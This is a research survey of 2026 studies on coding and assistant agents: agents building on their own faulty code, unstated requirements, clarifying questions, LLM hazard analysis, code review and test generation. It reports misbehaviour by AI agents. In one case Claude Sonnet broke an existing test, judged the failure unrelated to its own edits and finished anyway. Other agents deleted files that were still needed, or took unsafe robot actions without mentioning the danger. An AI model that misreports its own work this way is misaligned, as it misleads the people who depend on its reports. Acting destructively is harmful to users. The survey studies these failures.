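In SWE-CI, the agents' successful code scored worse than the human developers' code on a standard measure of maintainability, for all 20 models. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents struggle more when they build on code that agents wrote, using 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects. An agent did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The task and the hidden tests were the same both times.

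Across five coding systems and two models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

In one case, Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to change a library that reads lists of edits to files. Its first change split the input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. In the next task, it reused that faulty logic and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the human developers' code instead.

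The gap seems to have come mainly from faults already in the agent's code, rather than from messy code. Two thirds of the agent-written starting points failed at least one test from an earlier task, either because the agent had never got that task right or because it had broken something later. When the agent's earlier changes passed all their tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the agent did about as well as it did from the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better).

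Nobody told the agents about these faults or asked for repairs, and the tests that would have exposed them were hidden. Only 1.9% of the tasks that began with such faults ended with all the tests passing. This approximates how often an agent repairs an existing fault unprompted, but the real rate could be higher because a repair counted only if the agent also completed the new task. Agents got no credit for warning about a fault. Some of the faults were in code that the new task gave the agent no reason to read, since 55 of the 200 later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones.

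The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and half of the human developers' changes involved 17 lines or fewer outside the tests. Larger systems have more places where an old fault can affect a new feature, so old faults may well do more harm there.

Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests still pass before treating a change as finished. That would catch many regressions, but not the double charge, because the shop has no test for it.

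## Experiments on incomplete requests: unstated requirements and questions not asked

Developers seldom tell a coding agent everything they want. The agent can work out the rest from the code, ask about it or guess. Several recent experiments test how well agents handle these gaps, either by removing requirements from a request or by looking for requirements the developer never stated. These experiments are the most direct tests of what models do unprompted, but they all depend on someone's judgment of what the request should have meant.

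### What real requests leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, examined 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer described only the bug or feature, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, contained as little information.

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues turned 381 benchmark tasks into short, casual requests like the real ones, leaving the code and tests unchanged. Seven models solved an average of 46.8% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 40.4% with the short requests. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the leading models of summer 2026.

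A loss of 6.4 points is fairly small. The agents failed about 60% of the tasks with the short requests and about 53% with the full descriptions, so the missing information explains roughly a tenth of the failures. Usually the agents either worked it out from the code or didn't need it.

The effect depended on what was missing. Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. On bug fixes, leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the score by 8.0 points on average. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's computer and all other extras lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature, which raised the score by 3.4 points. Only about 5% of the real requests stated the desired behaviour or the reason. The casual tone made no consistent difference.

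It makes sense that the desired behaviour matters most. Suppose a developer at the shop writes, "Checkout crashes when a voucher covers the whole order." An agent can reproduce the crash by itself, but the code may not show whether the shop wants to accept a £0 order without calling the payment service or refuse vouchers that large. Either change would stop the crash, and the developer could have said which was wanted in one more sentence.

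### Requirements nobody could guess

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, report much worse results. They removed some requirements from the description of each of 49 small programming problems, then tested whether models' code met those requirements anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions to each problem. Over 92% of the solutions passed a test of the remaining requirements. Of those, an average across problems of 54.5% of Sonnet's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test of the removed requirements.

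One description asked for the unique elements in a list but didn't say to sort them in ascending order, which a hidden test required. Every solution that passed the stated test failed the hidden one. The only example the models saw was a list that was already sorted, so it gave no hint that sorting was required, and many programmers would rather keep the original order.

Another problem was to write a function that swaps upper and lower case in text. The hidden requirement, which even a careful programmer could not have inferred from the request, was that text with no letters should be reversed, so that "1234" becomes "4321".

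On more than 90% of the problems, either all of a model's passing solutions met the hidden requirements or none did. Haing and colleagues take this as a sign that the violations are systematic rather than random. The violations may be systematic, but a requirement that nobody could guess would produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't separate guessable requirements from unguessable ones, so its overall rates are poor evidence of how well models infer what people want. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that each problem reflects one person's reasonable interpretation.

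### Requirements taken from an accepted change

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) looked for requirements that real requests left unstated. The researchers collected 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 Python and Java projects, along with the change that developers eventually accepted for each one. Although the requests averaged 301 words, the researchers counted about 4.5 unstated requirements per request.

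Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) attempted every task twice with each of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. They solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%. The paper dates from August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol classified each failed run by where the agent first went wrong, based on the record of its work. Failures to understand the requirements made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the agent and model, and were the largest group for most combinations. Errors in writing the code made up 7.4% to 37.4%, and errors in planning 5.5% to 17.8%. These are shares of all runs, including successful ones, so the shares of failed runs are higher. For example, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 60.7% of its runs, and two thirds of those failures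 were failures to understand the requirements.

One of the tasks comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up messy data. A user reported that it removed spaces from the ends of values when importing tab-separated (TSV) files, even with trimming switched off. The unstated requirement was that the import of comma-separated (CSV) files should not change.

Suppose a TSV file contains the value "  lamp", with two spaces in front. With trimming off, OpenRefine should keep the spaces, but the library that splits the lines into values removes them by default. The developers added two lines to the library's settings that turn off this removal for TSV files only. An agent could also fix the user's import by changing code that TSV and CSV imports share, but CSV imports might then behave differently.

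This requirement seems fair, since the request mentions only TSV and the code has a separate branch for it. Still, if CSV imports had had the same fault, many users would have been glad to have both fixed. The narrower fix is the right one because of the accepted change.

The same doubt applies to the whole benchmark, because GPT-5.4 wrote the list of unstated requirements after reading the accepted change. The same model and two of the researchers then checked that the evidence supported each one. This check shows that the requirements match the change the developers made, but not that a good developer could have known them beforehand. Some were probably choices that look obvious only in hindsight. For example, Claude Code's record covered only 54.2% of the requirements about code structure and naming, and Codex's only 42.0%, but there is often more than one good way to structure code or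 name its parts. A better test would give several experienced developers only the request and the code, and keep the requirements that most of them listed.

Zhou, Chong and colleagues checked the automated judge against people on 50 failed runs, and it agreed with them on 46. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. That is good enough for a broad comparison, but it only shows that the judge applied the researchers' rule much as people would. The rule assigns each failure to the earliest mistake, which favours missed requirements as the cause. If an agent missed a requirement and then wrote broken code, the run counts as a requirement failure, even though knowing the requirement wouldn't have prevented the failure.

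The judge's findings also seem to depend on how much an agent writes down. OpenCode solved slightly more tasks than Claude Code (33.0% against 32.8%), but the judge found that OpenCode's record identified the right place to edit only 43.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code. An agent can hardly fix code without finding it, so OpenCode probably wrote less about what it was doing. This could also explain some of the differences in requirement failures. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex and Claude Code solved almost the same share of tasks, but the judge attributed failure to requirements in 26.4% of Codex's runs and 40.5% of Claude Code's.

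### Requirements nobody would dispute

Some requirements are hard to dispute even when a request doesn't state them. In one informal test, GPT-5 mini wrote a minimal version of git, the program developers use to record successive versions of a project's files. Its version passed a set of simple tests, but it let a project save and overwrite files outside the project's own folder. For example, a project could contain a file recorded as `../../notes.txt`, where each `..` means "one folder up", and switching to that version of the project would replace the user's own notes.

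The instructions didn't forbid this, presumably because nobody would think to. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, did better overall but still let files end up outside the project folder in 75% of runs, which may mean three out of four, since there were only a few runs.

Such a case is hard to turn into a benchmark. A test for escaping files penalises the agent for something the instructions never mentioned. Adding the rule to the instructions makes the test fair, but a benchmark that states every requirement can only measure whether an agent follows the requirements, not whether it would have thought of them.

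Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by leaving clues where an agent could find them. Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone. The agent gets a short request and can look through files, settings and apps before it acts, but it can't ask the user anything. Two experts had to agree that each unstated requirement was discoverable and that most users would share it.

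In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of those four belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and deleted only the two that were safe to delete. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both scored far higher overall, deleted all four.

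An agent passes a scenario only if it meets all the criteria. The best of the 16 models in the paper, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios and met 72.7% of the criteria. The category closest to system failures is "catastrophic risk", with 56 scenarios in which the agent could do something irreversible. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in this category, passing 50.0%, while the small open model GPT-OSS-20B passed 8.9%. When the task was to archive old documents, 68% of agents never checked which files were still awaiting legal review, though they could have looked it up.

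Agents also often did only part of what was needed. When two people wanted to share one pair of earphones, 89% of agents merged the left and right channels so that both listeners would hear everything, but only 11% also corrected a balance setting that made one earphone much quieter than the other.

The pass rates don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. During construction, a model repeatedly made the scenarios harder until another model failed them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The scores are more useful for comparing models.

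Later models haven't consistently done better. The leaderboard, marked as last updated in March 2026, had Claude Opus 4.6 first with 53.2%, and the best score on catastrophic risk was 57.1%. The newer Opus 4.7 passed 42.4% at its default setting. GPT-5.4 passed 27.3%, well below the older GPT-5 at 44.9%, and took fewer steps per scenario (4.0 against 5.6). The lower step count fits the researchers' finding that agents often fail because they act without looking around first. The leaderboard didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

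Both authors work for Labelbox, which runs the leaderboard and invites companies to submit their models, so the results aren't independent. The page is also inconsistent. Its text reports a gain of 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from more reasoning, but its table shows a slight fall, from 28.3% to 27.8%.

### Agents that can ask

An agent can ask the user when the code and the surroundings don't settle a question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that they need to ask, and whether the answers help. GPT-4o shortened 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as code and error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and used the full report to answer the agent's questions.

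Without an instruction to interact, the models almost never asked questions, either because they missed the gaps or because their training had discouraged interruptions. The researchers then gave each agent a full or shortened report and one of three instructions. The mildest said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the next told it to check that it had all the necessary information before starting, and the strongest said that asking questions was critical to success. Each table entry gives the share of shortened reports the agent asked about, followed by the share of full reports it asked about needlessly.

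| Model | May ask | Check first | Asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

No instruction worked for every model. Changing the instruction raised the share of shortened reports that Sonnet 3.5 asked about from a fifth to nine tenths, which suggests that it could already recognise the gaps. Llama asked about full and shortened reports almost equally often, so its questions don't show whether it noticed a gap. Qwen never asked under any instruction. DeepSeek asked less often as the instructions encouraged questions more strongly, which is hard to explain.

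The shortened reports should also have been easy to recognize as incomplete, whereas a real request that lacks one crucial fact can look complete.

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask the user questions. All six then solved significantly more of the shortened tasks, with a relative gain of up to 74% (for example, from 20 tasks out of 100 to about 35). Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full reports. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the simulated user always replied at once and could name the files that needed changing.

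Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about what the program should do. Qwen asked roughly six, some of which it could have answered from the code.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much larger version of the problem. In each of 480 tasks, the agent had to build a whole program from a vague description of about 276 tokens, while the full requirements averaged 6,764 tokens. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, but the user could give only answers that the researchers had prepared.

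The agents asked questions, but their programs still failed most of the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 13 of its 16 questions and uncovered 69.6% of the hidden requirements, and its programs passed 38.2% of the tests. GPT-5.5 used about 12 questions and uncovered 73.7% of the requirements, and its programs passed 37.2%. None of the other four models did better.

Boundary cases were harder still. Opus 4.8 passed 48.5% of the example cases it could obtain by asking, and 35.5% of an extra set of tests for extreme values and other awkward inputs. GPT-5.5 passed 50.3% and 32.8%, respectively.

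Some of these awkward cases may be unfair. The expected answer in each is whatever the original program did, which may have been an accident that no requirement mentions. Peng and colleagues checked their written requirements against the example cases and the original tests, but not against this extra set. They also used Opus 4.8 to find mistakes in the requirements and tests, which may have given that model a slight advantage.

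### Knowing a requirement and meeting it

Unstated requirements may not be the main obstacle, since supplying them did not always solve the problem. On 50 of the smaller tasks, Peng and colleagues added all the prepared answers to the vague description before the agent started, so it had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than when they were given the full requirements in one coherent document.

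A second experiment kept the available information the same but changed its form. By default, an agent had to ask for the example cases. When Peng and colleagues put them in GLM-5.1's working folder as files, the model's score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The share of hidden requirements it uncovered by asking hardly changed (63.8% without the files, 61.2% with them). The model apparently gained from having concrete cases to check its program against.

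This is a reason to be careful with SWE-RPG's conclusion that missed requirements are the main bottleneck. An agent may never identify a requirement, or it may identify one and then lose track of it or get it wrong. Better questions would help only with the first kind of failure. Rerunning the failed SWE-RPG tasks with the missing requirements added to the request would show how many failures were of that kind.

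### Does an incomplete request permit any reasonable reading?

A developer might object that someone who leaves out a requirement shouldn't fault the agent for picking a sensible reading. This seems right for DevIntent's unsorted list. It is also practical, because nobody can spell out everything. An agent that asked about each of the 4.5 unstated requirements in a typical SWE-RPG task would interrupt the developer four or five times during one bug fix.

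The objection is much weaker for the double charge. No sensible reading of "add a retry to the order service" includes charging a customer twice. The same goes for a version of git that overwrites files outside the project. People leave such requirements out because they seem too obvious to mention or because they don't know about the danger, and neither reason means they agreed to the result. The harder cases are in the middle, such as OpenRefine's CSV imports or the unstated preconditions in ContractEval, where competent developers could disagree about what the request requires.

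An agent that is free to make a choice itself can still tell the user what it chose. A line such as "I kept the elements in their original order" lets the user object. Most of these experiments give no credit for such a statement because they score only the finished code or the final state of the phone. Their failure rates therefore probably overstate how often a user would be left unaware of a choice. Ambig-SWE does record whether the agent speaks up, but it counts only questions.

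Asking more often leads to more needless interruptions, especially when few requests lack something important. Half of the reports in Ambig-SWE were incomplete by design. If only 100 of every 1,000 requests were incomplete, Claude Sonnet 3.5, when told to check first, would ask about 91 of them and about 216 of the 900 complete ones (24%), so 70% of its interruptions would be needless. With the strongest instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 82 of the incomplete requests and 27 of the complete ones, so a quarter of its interruptions would be needless. The true share of incomplete requests is unknown, but the small loss in RealSWE suggests that a bare request often contains enough information.

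Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Roughly, an agent should ask when

chance of guessing wrong × time lost if wrong > time the question takes

In an invented example, a question takes five minutes of the user's attention and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong. If the wrong sort order takes ten minutes to fix, the expected loss is one minute, so the agent should choose an order and mention it. If replacing deleted interview recordings would take 20 hours, the expected loss is two hours, so it should ask first. Mentioning the choice afterwards works for the sort order, but the recordings would already be gone. An agent that hasn't noticed the choice can't make this comparison at all.

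## Experiments that ask for failures directly: hazard analysis, code review and test writing

In the experiments so far, the model was asked to do something else, such as write a function or fix a bug, and any attention it gave to failures was extra. This section covers tasks where the model is asked to find failures, as when an engineer wants a list of hazards, a developer wants a change reviewed, or a team wants tests for existing code. Models' performance on these tasks limits how well we can expect them to do unprompted.

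### Three procedures for finding failures

Engineers who build chemical plants and medical equipment follow procedures that require them to ask the same questions about every part of a design, instead of waiting for somebody to think of the right failure.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes through a system part by part. The team lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

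RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

A team doing an FMEA of the shop's payment service would list failures such as "crashes" and "charges the wrong amount". They would find the double charge only if they also listed "reply arrives late" as a network failure and traced its effects through both services.

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the 1960s, examines what flows between the parts of a system. A team takes one flow at a time, such as coolant in a pipe, and applies guide words like "no", "more" or "late" to it. Applying "late" to the payment service's reply leads fairly directly to the double charge.

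*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is based on the idea that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. That is very close to the definition of a boundary failure. For each command that one part gives another, the team asks how giving it, or not giving it, could cause harm. The table does this for the order service's request to charge a card.

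| How the command can be unsafe | At the shop |
|---|---|
| The order service doesn't send it | The shop posts a lamp that nobody has paid for |
| It sends it when it shouldn't | The payment service has already charged the card, so the customer pays twice |
| It sends it too early or too late | A retry arrives while the first charge is still running, or 60 hours later, after the payment service has deleted the key |
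| It stops too soon or carries on too long | The order service gives up after one timeout and cancels an order the customer has paid for |

The second row is the double charge. The team would then ask why the order service might send the request at that moment, and find that it treats a missing reply as a failed payment.

A model that fills in such a table doesn't have to come up with the questions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used a similar checklist of six ways a command can go wrong and found models effective at working through it.

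### Comparisons with expert analyses

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, an early test of ChatGPT, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that the model might be inadequate without human intervention.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), four later models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, wrote complete HAZOP worksheets from a diagram of pipes and instruments. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If 19–37% of those were valid, an engineer would have to read all 34 to find about 7 to 13 valid ones.

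A similarity score can be high even when the content is wrong. "Pressure rises because the outlet valve is closed" and "pressure rises because the outlet valve is open" differ by one word, but only the closed valve would normally raise the pressure. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found the same problem in other engineering documents. An automatic measure rated the models' versions as very similar to the experts', but a manual comparison showed that the models settled requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much.

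Fewer papers report recall, the share of the experts' hazards that a model finds. *From Documents to Database* (2025) reports it for one part of an FMEA, the list of places where a machine can fail. A small model, Granite 3 8B, wrote these lists for 12 types of equipment. When it had the whole reference document for the equipment, its precision was 99% and its recall was 84%. It did far worse without any documents, and relevant documents raised its precision by up to 20 times. This supports the view that missing facts explain many omissions. But a pump's manual names most of the parts that can fail, and it is less likely to describe how two parts can fail together.

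### Hazards that the experts had missed

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) looked for hazards that earlier analyses had left out for the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web program that plans cancer patients' radiotherapy. Human teams had done two FMEAs of the program, and the larger one listed 290 possible failures. Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers then questioned four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in whatever way they liked.

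The models suggested 190 failures. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses hadn't listed. The experts rated most of these as minor, with an average RPN of 36 and only three above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. The models' scores averaged 110 because the models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect than the experts did. Anyone who sorted the list by the models' scores would have spent a lot of time on minor failures.

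All three high-risk failures were about who checks what. In the worst, with an RPN of 360 (8 × 5 × 9), a staff member skips the quality checks because they assume the software or a colleague has already done them. The software works as designed and the staff member's belief is reasonable, so this is a boundary failure between a program and its users. An earlier FMEA had already listed a similar failure, "necessary physics QA not performed", but Nair and colleagues argue that the cause is different.

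So models can suggest interaction failures that an expert team missed, at least when experts keep questioning the models. The study can't show how many of the experts' own hazards the models would have found, because the team excluded failures that the earlier analyses had identified.

Models seem to do worse alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two systems-based methods, including STPA, and found that the models failed to use systems thinking and didn't follow up on their own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious weakness in STPA, because each step builds on the one before.

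### A blank for every question

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that generates the questions so that the model doesn't have to remember them all. The model first describes the system's controllers and the commands they give. The tool then creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each command can be unsafe, and the model must either describe a danger or explain why none applies. If the shop's services exchanged 10 kinds of command, there would be 40 entries. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system.

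This is a good way to stop a model from skipping questions about commands it has listed, but it can't help with commands the model left out. If the model describes the order service as "requests payment" and omits the retry, the entries may never lead it to check what a second request would do. The model can also dismiss an entry with a plausible but wrong explanation, and the tool would count that entry as complete.

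Tetteh and colleagues also found that the match rate between two hazard analyses was 43–61 percentage points lower when they compared hazards by shared words than by meaning. Comparing by meaning may count too many matches, but a study could report very different recall for the same model depending on how it decides that two descriptions refer to the same hazard.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, likewise found that a structured process with reference documents produced better hazard lists than an off-the-shelf model. In its one limited manufacturing case, the better lists were still less complete than those experts wrote by themselves.

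### Dangers that exist only in combination

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) provides the clearest test of interactions. Five models assessed readings from several sensors at a time. They were almost perfect when one reading was above its limit, but rarely or never gave a warning when several readings were high and each was below its own limit. This was true of every model in all 20 scenarios of that kind, and presenting the readings as a table didn't reliably help.

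Dividing each reading by its limit and adding up the results would catch many such cases. Three gases at 60% of their limits give 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, and anything above 1 is a reason for concern if all three affect the lungs in the same way. The models could easily do this sum, so they probably treated each reading as a separate question.

It is less clear whether a warning was warranted. High temperature and high noise together don't necessarily indicate a problem, and experts had not yet validated some of the expected answers. The only model named in the conclusion, GPT-4o, is also two years old. Still, the pattern resembles the one in SpecBench's databases, where each clause worked by itself.

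Models also find it hard to spot danger caused by inaction. This was the hardest category for every model in *PASTABench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise risks as a series of events unfolds. GPT-4o's "Good Rate" in that category was only 23.3%.

Asking models to identify hazards also produces false alarms. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), nearly all the models reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes that contained none. At that rate, most of a model's warnings would be wrong if few scenes were dangerous.

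### Reviewing a change

Somebody usually reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the shared code, and many companies now have a model do some of this work.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested how many real defects such reviewers find. They took bugs from SWE-bench, traced each one back to the pull request that last changed the faulty lines, and had models review that request. Their main results come from 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. They used two measures:

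detection rate = pull requests whose known defect the review identifies ÷ all pull requests

usefulness rate = comments that identify the defect or make another valid suggestion ÷ all comments

The best reviewers, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, detected about 33% of the known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged Gemini by its comments would probably be pleased and wouldn't notice how many defects it had missed.

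The figure of a third is for defects that had all got past whatever checks the project's own developers made and into a released or shared version of the program. A random sample of defects in new code would include many that are easier to catch. Some of the pull requests may also not have caused the fault, because the last change to a line could have been a harmless edit such as renaming a variable.

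The detection rate also depends on the three language models that marked the reviews. On a sample of 60 reviews, one of the models agreed with the majority of three expert developers 71.7% of the time. Agreement among the experts wasn't much better, ranging from 0.48 to 0.75 between pairs.

Serious defects were easier to find. When GPT-5.2 criticised and revised its own review in a second pass, it detected 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. GPT-5-mini detected similar shares, 48.8% and 26.0%. The second pass raised the detection rates of all four models that Pereira and colleagues tested this way by 3 to 13 percentage points, though GPT-5.2's overall gain could be due to chance.

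GPT-5.2's largest gain from a second pass was on compatibility defects, the kind closest to boundary failures. It found 12.8% of them with one pass and 43.6% with two. These percentages suggest that there were only 13 such defects, so the gain would be about four defects. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a second pass helps with connections.

The benchmark provides little other evidence about boundary failures. Of the 174 defects, 82.8% are "structural", mostly errors of logic, which leaves 30 for all the other categories, including interfaces between components. Pereira and colleagues also had a model discard every defect that a reviewer couldn't infer from the change itself. That filter would have removed most defects that depend on another service. The 33% detection rate therefore applies to defects visible in the change, and the rate for other defects may well be lower. GPT-6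 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 weren't among the models tested.

### Beyond the changed lines

A reviewer often sees only the *diff*, the lines that a change adds and removes. The diff for the shop's retry wouldn't show how the payment service handles repeated requests. According to *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a reviewer limited to the diff mostly can't detect faults that cross files or changes that break a distant part of the program.

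An agent that can explore the whole codebase may still look in the wrong places or fill its context with irrelevant code. OpenCodeReview, a tool published by Alibaba, controls the search more tightly. It uses fixed rules to choose which files to review and what to look for. A separate agent then reviews each file and can look up code elsewhere with a few search tools. Finally, a model that sees only the diff deletes comments it can show to be false.

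On 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments, the tool scored an F1 of 25.10% with Claude Opus 4.6. The same model scored 11.57% in Claude Code, so the tool's way of searching more than doubled the score. Even the higher score is low. If precision and recall were equal, the tool would find about two of the 7.5 expert comments on an average pull request, and three quarters of its comments would match no expert comment. The overall score doesn't separate cross-file faults from local ones, so the gain may not have come from reading other files. Alibaba's developers ran the comparison themselves.

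Comments that match no known error can still be correct. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false positive, even when it correctly identified an error already in the document. Precision measured on such benchmarks is therefore a lower bound on the true precision.

Some faults emerge only over several revisions of a change. One revision of the order service might add the retry and the next might shorten the timer from ten seconds to two, though each looks harmless alone. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on multi-round reviews. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 scores in most programming languages, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 reported few defects and missed many. Existing review tools struggled with defects whose evidence built up across revisions.

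### When a review makes the code worse

A prompted reviewer will usually make some comment, and another agent may then act on it. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (Imbue, 2026) reports the results of running three agents in sequence on bug fixes. One agent wrote the fix, a second reviewed it, and a third responded to the review. Imbue makes one of the reviewers it tested.

The reviewer raised issues with eight of the 15 fixes that had already passed every test. For six of them it asked for more tests, which are not really false alarms, and for the other two it pointed to possible errors in the code. After the third agent responded, one of the 15 fixes no longer passed.

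In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noticed the failure, decided it was unrelated to its changes, and finished.

Longer reviews led to larger edits. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it had the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it had a summary. Telling it to address an issue only when it was confident of the fix prevented the worst damage. Across all the tasks, review made no statistically significant difference to the average score, because most changes didn't affect the test results and a few gains offset a few losses.

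### Do generated tests reach the error paths?

Teams also ask models to write tests, and usually judge those tests by *coverage*. Line coverage is the share of lines of code that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of condition outcomes, such as the true and false sides of an `if`, that the tests trigger.

Current models do well by these measures. *NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) combined a model with a solver. For example, if a branch runs only when an order's total is negative, the solver finds a suitable total and the model writes a test that uses it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool covered 92.91% of lines and 88.89% of branches in 130 Java classes. An earlier tool without the solver covered 91.68% of lines with the same model, so a strong model needed little help from the solver. The solver made more difference with the older Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.87% against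 70.88%).

An average coverage of 89% doesn't show whether the untested 11% is mostly error handling. Even full coverage wouldn't show that the tests include every failure, because coverage measures only code that exists, and the program's author may have written none to handle a slow reply. The two-line version of `already_paid` shown earlier calls the payment service and returns its answer. One test with a prompt reply covers 100% of that function without testing what happens when the reply is late or missing.

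The tool also keeps only the tests that pass. When a test fails, the tool sends the error back to the model for another attempt. That makes sense if the test is wrong, but if the code is wrong, a correct test will fail and the tool will revise or discard it. The resulting tests are useful for catching later regressions, but they can't expose existing faults.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much faulty code misleads a model that writes tests from it. The study gave 11 models either the correct or the faulty version of a piece of code and checked whether their tests caught the fault. In 41 cases from real projects, tests written from the correct code caught 13.5% of the faults (between five and six), while tests written from the faulty code caught 7.1% (about three).

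The faulty-code figure is the relevant one in practice, since a developer looking for a fault doesn't have the corrected version. Suppose the payment service wrongly refuses orders that a voucher has reduced to £0. A model that reads the code may write a test requiring that refusal. The test passes until someone corrects the fault, then fails and makes the correction look like a mistake.

Adding a description of what the code should do improved fault detection by a relative 34%, because the model then had something other than the code to go by. A description wouldn't help with the £0 order case, however, if it didn't mention such orders. The models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may contradict the code they are given more often.

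### The same model, asked and not asked

The best evidence on whether a model leaves out problems it could find would come from giving it the same faults twice, once with a request to look for problems and once without. None of the studies of hazards, reviews or tests above does this. In software, the experiment on shortened bug reports by Vijayvargiya and colleagues comes close, because it varied the instruction to check but kept the reports the same. But it measured whether agents noticed missing details in a request, not whether they noticed that a design can fail.

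Among newer models, the closest comparison comes from robotics. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden danger. One instruction, for example, was to move everything that needed to stay cold into a fridge for chemicals, and one of the items was a *Salmonella* culture. The models either gave a single response, in words or as a plan, or controlled a robot one command at a time, in text or in a simulator. They had the same information about the danger each time and were never asked to look for one.

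When the models answered once, they took or recommended the unsafe action in 21% of episodes, and in 3% of those they never mentioned the danger. When they controlled the robot step by step, they chose the unsafe action in 43% of episodes and never mentioned the danger in 32% of those. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all episodes with an unsafe choice and no mention of the danger, about 0.6% for single answers and 14% for step-by-step control.

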